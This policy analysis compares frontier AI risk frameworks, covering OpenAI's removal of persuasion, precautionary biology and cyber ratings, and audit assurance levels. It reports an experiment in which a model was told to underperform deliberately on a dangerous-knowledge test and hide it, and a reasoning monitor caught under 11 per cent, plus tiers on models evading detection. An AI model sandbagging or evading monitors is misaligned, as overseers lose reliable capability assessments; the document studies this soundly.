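This shows that developers can measure persuasion of individuals, but it is much less clear that the results "closely track" the potential for severe harm, because an ethical experiment cannot cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues also note that their measure of success includes people whom the model persuaded by fair means. Biology has a similar problem, since non-experts made gains on written protocols that the laboratory trial cited by CSIS did not confirm. OpenAI rightly keeps biology despite this gap between the test and the real harm, so a similar gap should not be enough to exclude persuasion.

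OpenAI cited the severity condition. Most scams and propaganda do not kill thousands of people. However, the definition counts only death, grave injury and economic damage, so a manipulated election could put the wrong government in power for years without counting as severe. Whether persuasion meets the condition also depends on how persuasive a model one has in mind. In 2023 OpenAI described critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it is hard to see how the harm from such a weapon could fail to be severe. OpenAI seems to have judged persuasion mainly by the misuse it was already seeing, whereas in biology it considers future models that could contribute to millions of deaths.

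The fourth condition refers to scale and cost as well as to the outcome. Propaganda is not new, but OpenAI originally worried that models would make persuasive content almost free to produce, which would be new.

The last condition is the only technical reason for the exclusion that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, could find. His commentary on the revision, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts the reasoning behind the condition, which is that there is less need to prepare for a harm society can deal with after it starts. But it argues that strong persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the AI would also have persuaded the people who needed to undo it. This argument is good for models at the critical level but weaker for the medium-rated models of 2025, whose claims journalists and political opponents could still answer.

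OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk with consequences that are hard to predict. If a potentially irremediable harm is enough to justify tracking self-improvement, Mowshowitz's argument should be enough to justify tracking persuasion at the critical level. Self-improvement may well deserve its place, but the five conditions leave so much to judgement that a developer can apply them strictly to one risk and generously to another.

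### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is only part of the company's safety work. This aim is reasonable, because a company that runs the same elaborate process for every possible harm has less time for the worst ones.

OpenAI also argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, and cited its work on standards and state laws for showing where media content comes from. Mowshowitz agrees that this may suit medium risks, but doubts that society could cope with an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. In his view, the point of preparing is to track such an ability before it arrives.

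The company's other main argument is that monitoring works better than testing in advance. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a group of accounts that were promoting a self-described expert institute as part of a covert Russian influence campaign. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. The ban is some evidence that monitoring catches real misuse, and a laboratory test of the model would not have identified the people behind it. But nobody can count the campaigns that OpenAI missed, and what it learns after release comes too late to inform the decision to release.

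Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a weapons attack.

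The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, on a different point. Adler was happy overall to see the framework updated, but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose.

### Was it avoidance?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models approached those risks. The timing fits that worry, since the rating of OpenAI's models for persuasion had risen to medium. The next level would have required safeguards strong enough to bring the rating back down, and these are hard to design for a product that people use to write speeches and advertisements.

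But a medium rating did not prevent a release, so OpenAI gained nothing immediate by abolishing it. The company also moved nuclear threats off the tracked list in the same revision, with no obvious commercial advantage. It based its five conditions partly on Meta's framework, so it probably did not invent them to remove persuasion.

Critics could point out that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category, although the only requirement is the potential to contribute to severe harm. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's judgement, but it is weaker evidence of avoidance, because the research category would have committed the company to study the risk and share its findings, but not to hold back a model.

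OpenAI's internal records could tell us much more about its motive. In 2023 the company committed to forecasting how each risk would develop. If a forecast from early 2025 predicted that the next model would reach high on persuasion, avoidance would be a much more likely explanation. If it predicted that models would stay at medium for years, there would have been little to avoid. Dated drafts could show whether staff wrote the five conditions before or after they knew which categories would fail. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept running its old persuasion tests and how later models scored. No such forecasts or drafts appear to be public, and the public evidence is consistent with either motive.

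Whether OpenAI acted in good faith may not matter much to a regulator, because a later model could have become far more persuasive without triggering any safeguards under the Preparedness Framework.

### The 2026 framework has no tiers for manipulation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for each of the other risks that the Code lists, shortened here:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
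|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives technical help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
| CBRN | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
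| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly equals a human expert on long tasks; reliably evades detection in various tests | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

In a short paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although manipulation has no tier. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one.

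The Code requires measurable tiers for every listed risk, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation appears to fall short of this requirement, as does Microsoft's. OpenAI's published framework is only a summary of the one it must give the AI Office, so the full version may contain the missing tiers. If it does not, calling the approach exploratory is a weak justification, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

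Preferring monitoring is also a weak excuse. A company can count monitoring as a safeguard when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it still has to decide before release, and the Code expects it to use tiers to do so.

Writing the tiers would admittedly be hard. Researchers could test for the medium level on OpenAI's 2023 scale by comparing a model's effect on readers with that of an op-ed, but OpenAI's models had already reached that level. At the next level, the country-wide change agent, testers would have almost nothing to measure. They could instead compare models with professional persuaders. But Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants, so current models may already have passed that tier too.

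Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its own framework in September 2025 for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. An outsider couldn't check whether a model meets this threshold without a number for "substantially", but the company at least has something to test against.

A complete set of tiers can become incomplete when a model reaches the highest one. The third cyber tier has almost the same wording as the critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Unless the company has since added a fourth tier, its cyber scale no longer has the unreached tier that the Code requires.

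The heading of the CBRN row covers nuclear and radiological threats, but the upper two tiers specify only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help much, and to leave some of the tests to governments. Still, a nuclear weapon would easily meet the severity condition, and OpenAI had moved nuclear threats to the research list largely because they are hard to study. The 2026 framework puts them back under a heading with three tiers, but a model that gave a novice serious help with a radiological device would not clearly reach the second tier. An auditor who checked only that each listed risk had tiers would miss this gap.

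### Why California's law leaves manipulation out

OpenAI wrote the 2026 framework to comply with California's SB 53 as well as the EU Code, but SB 53 would not have required it to cover manipulation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of three things:

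- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An influence campaign would usually fail every part of this. It consists of many small acts over months, so there may be no single incident, and its main effect is on people's beliefs and votes. Even if a model's propaganda set off a riot that killed 60 people, the case would not qualify, because writing propaganda at a user's request is not on the list of conduct. Fraud is a partial exception. The law's definition of theft includes theft by false pretence, so a model that on its own initiative swindled people out of more than $1 billion might qualify, if a court treated the swindle as one incident.

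SB 53 sets its thresholds at fifty deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both still exclude manipulation because neither counts the kind of harm it causes, and lowering the threshold does not change that. This is a problem for the legislator in the earlier example, who wanted safeguards to begin at the same level of harm in every domain. A seemingly neutral common measure would leave out any domain whose harms it does not count.

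### Who decides what is on the list

A uniform standard of evidence would not have kept persuasion in OpenAI's framework. The company could have applied the same burden of proof, quality of testing and confidence level to biology, cyber and self-improvement, and an auditor would have found all three in order. The criteria for including a domain were also uniform, at least on paper, and OpenAI removed persuasion under those criteria. A uniform standard therefore guards against reclassification only if someone other than the developer decides which domains the standard covers.

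The Code supports this. OpenAI designed the 2026 framework to meet legal requirements and used the Code's four risks, so the EU's list is very probably why the framework includes manipulation. But the missing tiers show that a fixed list is not enough.

Outsiders can also omit risks. California's legislators are independent of OpenAI, and their definition excludes manipulation too. But they settled it in public for every large developer at once, and no company can change it when its own models start to score badly. Outsiders may also be slow to notice a new danger, so a fixed list works best as a minimum, and companies should have to add any risks they find themselves, as the Code requires.

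Supporters of tailored standards could accept all this and still defend much of what OpenAI did. If monitoring catches most manipulation early, a false negative does less damage, so the formula for t gives a higher threshold for calling a model dangerous. But t reaches 100 per cent only if a false negative does no damage. Removing the category had much the same effect as setting t at 100 per cent, because no evidence about persuasion, however strong, could then trigger safeguards under the framework. OpenAI might answer that its usage rules apply to every model, whatever its score. It would still need to decide how persuasive a model must be before those rules are no longer enough.

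## Biology and cyber: classifying a model as dangerous when danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution, and in February 2026 it did the same in cyber for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on equally inconclusive evidence. Both times it followed a rule that Anthropic had also used, which is to treat a model as having a dangerous capability if the developer cannot rule that out. Because errors have quite different consequences in biology and cyber, these decisions are a good way to find out what drawbacks a uniform burden of proof would have.

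### Two precautionary decisions in biology

Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), make a model harder to misuse or steal. Anthropic's announcement explained that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

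Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on test tasks related to CBRN weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that the model could help a novice build a weapon, and Anthropic was still working out whether it needed ASL-3. Anthropic applied the protections anyway, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

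The rule did not require stricter protections for every new model. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, under ordinary protections because its gains were more modest. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and do tasks on a computer. It rated the model High in biology, although the model's system card reported mixed results. The model scored below the median scientist at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and no higher than earlier models on virology questions. But it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required long literature searches, whereas an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found its knowledge about as good as a specialist's, but also found errors that could set a moderately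 experienced person back by months.

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. It argued that each new model was only slightly better than the last, but that these small improvements could add up to cross the threshold. This is a good argument for precaution, since a developer that waits for one dramatic jump may never see it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

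In the same document, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cyber. The model could not complete either of two simulated attacks unless testers gave it part of the solution, so OpenAI had little reason to suspect it was dangerous.

### The same rule in cyber

By February 2026 there was more reason for suspicion. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws in software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage on a large scale or avoid discovery. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of OpenAI's tests for these skills, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached the cut-off on all three.

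OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this result as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. For instance, the simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. But OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out, so it treated the model as High. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that a month later OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time.

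OpenAI next applied the rule to its top tier, Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was. Its experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully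 hardened target, which is some evidence against the rating because the Critical tier concerns well-defended systems. OpenAI was still right to give more weight to the attacks that worked, since a failure may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

Another test, which OpenAI reported when it released Astra, supports the rating. Its 22 challenges were based on the kinds of software in the company's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The test was easier than breaking into a real system, because the models had the source code and did not face the further layers of protection that surround such software in practice.

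OpenAI took only 25 days to move from suspicion to a finding at the Critical tier in cyber. In biology, it has gone more than a year without reaching a finding at the High tier. When it released Astra in September 2026, it was still treating the model as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion. Findings in biology take longer partly because a cyber test can end in a working attack on an isolated computer, while nobody can responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen.

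A false positive in cyber may do serious harm, but further tests can correct it fairly soon. In biology the error could last for years, and each new model would probably inherit it. A regulator could limit the harm by requiring developers to review every precautionary rating after, say, six months, and to publish what evidence would make them lift it.

### Why a high score proves less than a low one

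In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Many capability tests work this way. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel either.

Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and they give it a test that 95 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 per cent, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 21 per cent. A developer who wanted proof of danger would still call a model that passed safe, whereas one who wanted danger ruled out would not. OpenAI therefore uses such tests as a first screen, then considers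 other evidence such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

A low score rules out a capability only if the model was trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that it would do this unprompted. It still weakens the case for any finding that rests on low scores, including Astra's ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.

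OpenAI's framework states the precautionary rule in general terms, without naming a domain, but in practice the rule cannot apply to manipulation, which has no tiers. OpenAI also does not commit to following the rule. It says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, and gives this as an example of a safety margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stricter protections, so an auditor could have found the company in breach. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its rule, because OpenAI describes its decisions as holistic judgements.

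Anthropic also wrote one rule for all its capability thresholds, but the rule did not cover Mythos Preview's hacking ability because the company's policy had no cyber threshold.

### Counting refusals as successes

When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes, it chose, as Martino Lena points out, to risk more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives. The effect is visible in the four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether the model had reached the High tier in biology:

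| Test | Cut-off | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The choice changed the result only on the test of practical know-how, where it moved Astra from well below the cut-off to well above it. Astra therefore exceeded the cut-off on three tests instead of two.

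This method can overstate a model's ability, since the model may refuse questions it would have got wrong. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. Training a model to be more cautious could therefore make it look more dangerous. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large gains mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, used a less extreme method and left refused questions out of its scores. The practical know-how test had 60 questions, so OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Without the refusals, its score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, still above the cut-off. OpenAI's conclusion on this test therefore doesn't depend on its most cautious assumption.

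A better solution is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this in several of its biology tests for the Critical tier. This leaves much less to argue about, although the extra training might change the model's abilities.

It is less clear whether OpenAI counts refusals as successes in every domain. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it described this as its general practice when deciding whether models have crossed capability thresholds, but it did so in the section on biology. For Astra, it describes the practice only for biology. Counting refusals as successes would make little sense in most of the cyber tests, where success means a working attack that a grader can check. For at least some of those tests, OpenAI instead gave Astra the permissions of a vetted security professional, which remove many refusals. Self-improvement tests are mainly ordinary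 programming and research tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse.

These differences are compatible with a uniform standard of evidence if the standard is that refusals must not hide a capability. An auditor could then accept different methods in biology and cyber, provided the developer explained how each one met the standard. Counting every refusal as a success would be a simpler rule, but it would give meaningless results in cyber.

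### One rule, perhaps two levels of proof

OpenAI used almost the same words in biology and cyber, but it may not have required the same amount of evidence. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High in cyber because it fell short on consistency, one of the three skills that OpenAI tested. Astra also missed one of its cut-offs in biology, for errors in published protocols, but OpenAI still treated it as High. OpenAI therefore appears more willing to keep a model below High in cyber than in biology.

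That would be a tailored standard described as a uniform one. Supporters of tailoring would approve, since under the formula for t, weaker suspicion justifies acting where a missed danger would do more harm. A more innocent possible explanation is that failing a test is stronger evidence of safety in cyber than in biology. OpenAI believes that a severe cyberattack requires all three skills, so failing one test is good evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. Failing one of the four biology tests rules out much less, because they overlap much more, all covering laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

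OpenAI has not published the probabilities behind its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. How strict the rule is also depends on where OpenAI sets the cut-offs. For three of its new biology tests at the Critical tier, it chose preliminary cut-offs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult. A developer could apply the precautionary rule to every domain and still make it stricter in one domain by lowering its cut-offs.

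This is a problem for the legibility argument. A regulator who reads "we cannot rule it out" in two chapters of a report might reasonably assume that the company was equally suspicious in both. To check, the regulator would need to know the cut-offs, the reasons for them, and how many of them a model must miss before the company rules out the capability.

### What the stricter class costs users

Some of the burden of precaution falls on people with legitimate uses for a model. In biology, the published figures suggest that safeguards block a small share of harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of benign biology requests, down from 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, the figure fell from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent. But Astra also refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent.

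Monitors make more mistakes on harder cases. OpenAI tested the monitor for ChatGPT agent on difficult examples, many of them close to the line between acceptable and dangerous. The monitor caught 84 per cent of the conversations it should have caught, but about 35 per cent of those it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI had deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous conversations. Anthropic limited false alarms for Opus 4 by aiming its filters at a narrow range of material, at first only material on biological weapons, and by exempting some vetted organisations.

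The cyber figures look far worse for users without special access. OpenAI measured how often its models completed several kinds of security work, with and without Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted access | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
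| Simulated attacks to test a client's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These numbers cover cyber tasks that OpenAI deliberately restricts because an attacker could use the same help, so they are not comparable with the biology numbers, which concern harmless requests. The cyber numbers do show how much a defender loses by being outside the programme.

They also show that the step from High to Critical made little difference to these two tasks. Although OpenAI had rated Sol only High, users with ordinary access could already do very little of this work with it. The main drawbacks of the Critical rating seem to be delay and interruptions.

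OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, nearly four weeks after announcing its suspicion. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, though it would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also reported a two-week pause in some training, but this followed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the pause should not all be attributed to the precautionary rule.

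Cyber safeguards also affect ordinary programmers. Vaughan (2026), in a developer's blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes how OpenAI's filters sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, and points to dozens of complaints from people doing legitimate coding. We cannot calculate an error rate from these complaints without knowing how many requests went through normally. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

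### Does the rule overcharge cyber defenders?

CSIS argues that policy should not restrict cyber-capable AI too heavily, and should make sure defenders can use it before attackers do. This is a serious objection to using one precautionary rule in both domains. A vaccine researcher may need help with a dangerous virus, but far more organisations run vulnerable software than work with such viruses. Defenders also need much the same help as attackers. To persuade a software company that a flaw is urgent, a researcher may have to demonstrate an attack that exploits it. If wrongly classifying a model as dangerous keeps thousands of defenders from using it, the restriction might leave more systems open to attack than it protects.

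A supporter of uniformity can reply that this is a complaint about the safeguards, and that the standard of proof can stay the same. The standard determines when OpenAI must treat a model as dangerous, and the company can decide separately what each group of users may do with it. It already does this to some extent. In cyber, individuals can apply for vetted access by verifying their identity, whereas the biology programme is for organisations. Vetted users of Astra completed 92 per cent of the exploit demonstrations, so a Critical rating need not stop defenders from doing this work.

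The reply is stronger than it first appears, because better safeguards also change how much harm a wrong verdict does. In the invented example at the start, the threshold in cyber was 20 per cent, so a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous was not classified as dangerous. Suppose vetted access cuts the harm from a false positive to a quarter of what it was. The threshold then falls to about 6 per cent, and classifying the model as dangerous does less expected harm than clearing it, in cyber as well as in biology. At least for this model, the two domains can then use the same standard of evidence because their safeguards differ.

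The calculation assumes that vetting keeps attackers out. If criminals can pass the checks or steal a vetted user's account, a dangerous rating prevents less harm. Vetting also works better for some defenders than for others. A large security company can easily prove who it is, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have more trouble, or may not know that the programme exists. When OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra, it planned to offer advanced cyber work to a small group of testers before other vetted users, so even well-qualified defenders could expect to wait.

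Different safeguards also cannot solve the problem of delay. Between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI had not released Astra to the public, so ordinary defenders could not use it, while an attacker with another capable model did not have to wait. Four weeks is probably a reasonable delay for checking a model that turned out to be able to break into well-defended systems. The delay would have been harder to justify if the suspicion had been wrong or the tests had taken a year.

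## Third-party audits of AI developers

An auditor who could see OpenAI's test records and internal discussions might learn whether the company was equally suspicious of its models in biology and in cyber. But to report that the evidence was equally strong, the auditor would need a definition of "strong" that fits both a laboratory protocol and a network attack. Accountants have had to solve a version of this problem, because they check claims about subjects as different as a bank's profits and a factory's carbon emissions.

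### Reasonable assurance and materiality

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong.

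These definitions stay the same whatever the subject, but neither contains a number. Auditors who use statistical sampling often aim for 95 per cent confidence, but the standard leaves the meaning of "acceptably low" to professional judgement.

Materiality is the size at which an error could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the report, so the auditor has to set it case by case. A £1 million mistake might be trivial in an oil company's accounts but enormous in a village school's. Under ISAE 3000, materiality doesn't depend on the level of assurance, because the same readers care about the same errors however hard the auditor looks for them. For AI models, materiality corresponds to the harm threshold and the level of assurance to the confidence level.

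Financial auditors also have a formula for how much testing they need:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor misses it. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent. If the chance of a material error before testing is 50 per cent, the tests can miss such an error at most 10 per cent of the time; if it is 20 per cent, they can miss it up to 25 per cent of the time. An auditor of AI models could likewise test much harder in cyber than in biology, say, while accepting the same audit risk in both. The difficulty, as with the formula for t, is that somebody has to estimate the chance of an error before testing.

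Accounting practice only partly supports a uniform standard. European Union law requires reasonable assurance on large companies' accounts but only limited assurance, a lower level of confidence, on the sustainability reports that the largest of them publish, partly because methods for checking sustainability are less mature. Readers can tell the two levels apart from the wording of the auditors' opinions. Auditors can use both levels and still be consistent, as long as each level means the same thing every time.

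An AI regulator could copy this and require reasonable assurance in biology but limited assurance in manipulation. The formula for t would justify different standards where the consequences of error differ, but not a lower standard just because a risk is hard to measure.

### One auditor, two claims

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 2 per cent of novices could use its new model to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. It also claims that the model would succeed in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts to take over a well-defended simulated network. The harm threshold is lower for biology than for cyber because a success in biology would be worse.

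The auditor wants to give reasonable assurance on both claims, which we take here to mean that a model at or above the threshold would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The simplest test passes a model only if it fails every attempt. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the auditor needs enough attempts to bring this down to 5 per cent. The table gives the number of attempts needed for three levels of confidence.

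| Confidence | Failed attempts needed in biology (2% threshold) | Failed attempts needed in cyber (10% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 16 |
| 95% | 149 | 29 |
| 99% | 228 | 44 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about five times as many failed attempts in biology as in cyber. A uniform standard can therefore be much harder to meet in biology simply because the harm threshold is lower there.

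Someone who favours tailoring might prefer 99 per cent confidence in biology and 80 per cent in cyber. Requiring 99 per cent in both would add only 28 simulated attacks, which are cheap to run, but the longer test would fail more harmless models. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of attacks is well below the threshold, but it would fail the 16-attempt test about 39 per cent of the time and the 44-attempt test about 74 per cent of the time. The auditor could reduce these false positives by running more attempts and allowing a few successes. This is practical in cyber, but in biology every attempt needs a person in a laboratory. Even 149 novices is nearly as many people as took part in the entire laboratory trial that CSIS cites.

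An auditor can substitute a lower harm threshold for higher confidence only if the harm comes in degrees. If the concern is that a model has learned one particular fact that would make an attack possible, there is no smaller version of the problem to look for, because the model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. To be more cautious, the auditor has to require higher confidence.

The calculation also accounts only for chance. All 149 failures could be misleading if the stand-in procedure is much harder than the dangerous one, or if the model fails on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to. An auditor who cannot resolve these doubts should not give reasonable assurance, however many attempts the developer pays for. An auditor held to one confidence level might therefore often give a positive opinion in cyber but have to refuse one in biology.

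### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts this idea for AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how deeply an auditor has looked into a company and how little the auditor has had to take on trust:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
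- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones soon move to AAL-2. The recommended level therefore varies with the company, not with the risk domain. The same levels cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. However, the proposal acknowledges that choosing the right level for a given context is complex, so a regulator could still demand a higher one in biology.

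It makes sense to use the same levels in every domain, because a company willing to falsify its biology results could also falsify its cyber results. But an AAL mainly concerns how far the auditor can trust the company, while a capability finding also depends on whether the tests predict real harm. With enough access, an auditor might confirm every score in OpenAI's biology tests and still not know whether Astra could help a novice in a laboratory. Two AAL-2 audits could therefore be equally thorough but leave different amounts of doubt about the models. A full standard would need a confidence level for the capability finding as well as an AAL.

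Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers other proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry.

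How much such audits help people compare risk domains depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they have to accept whatever confidence level the company chose, even an undefined one like Microsoft's "strong confidence". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Judging the practices requires a standard from outside the company, and there isn't one yet for confidence levels.

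### Who is qualified to judge which risk

The EU Code calls for independent external evaluators for each of its four risks, so the AI Office has to decide who counts as qualified. In July 2026 it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the web page that introduces the report, names three things that evaluators should have:

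- expertise in the domain, which by its nature differs between risks;
- the skills needed to evaluate systemic risks, which are largely general;
- freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, which is fully general.

An organisation could therefore be independent enough to assess all four risks but expert enough to assess only one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets the same independence conditions for every evaluator, including a ban on payment that depends on the findings. But it asks companies to bring in several organisations with expertise in different risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise proposes a general accreditation scheme with specialist endorsements.

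Requiring evaluators to have the same experience in every risk domain could reduce external testing in newer domains. Many organisations have tested models for hacking ability, but probably far fewer have a long record of testing for manipulation. If the Office demands the same record in both, more companies will fail to find a qualified manipulation tester and so qualify for the Code's exemption from external testing. The Office would do better to accept less experienced evaluators in new domains.

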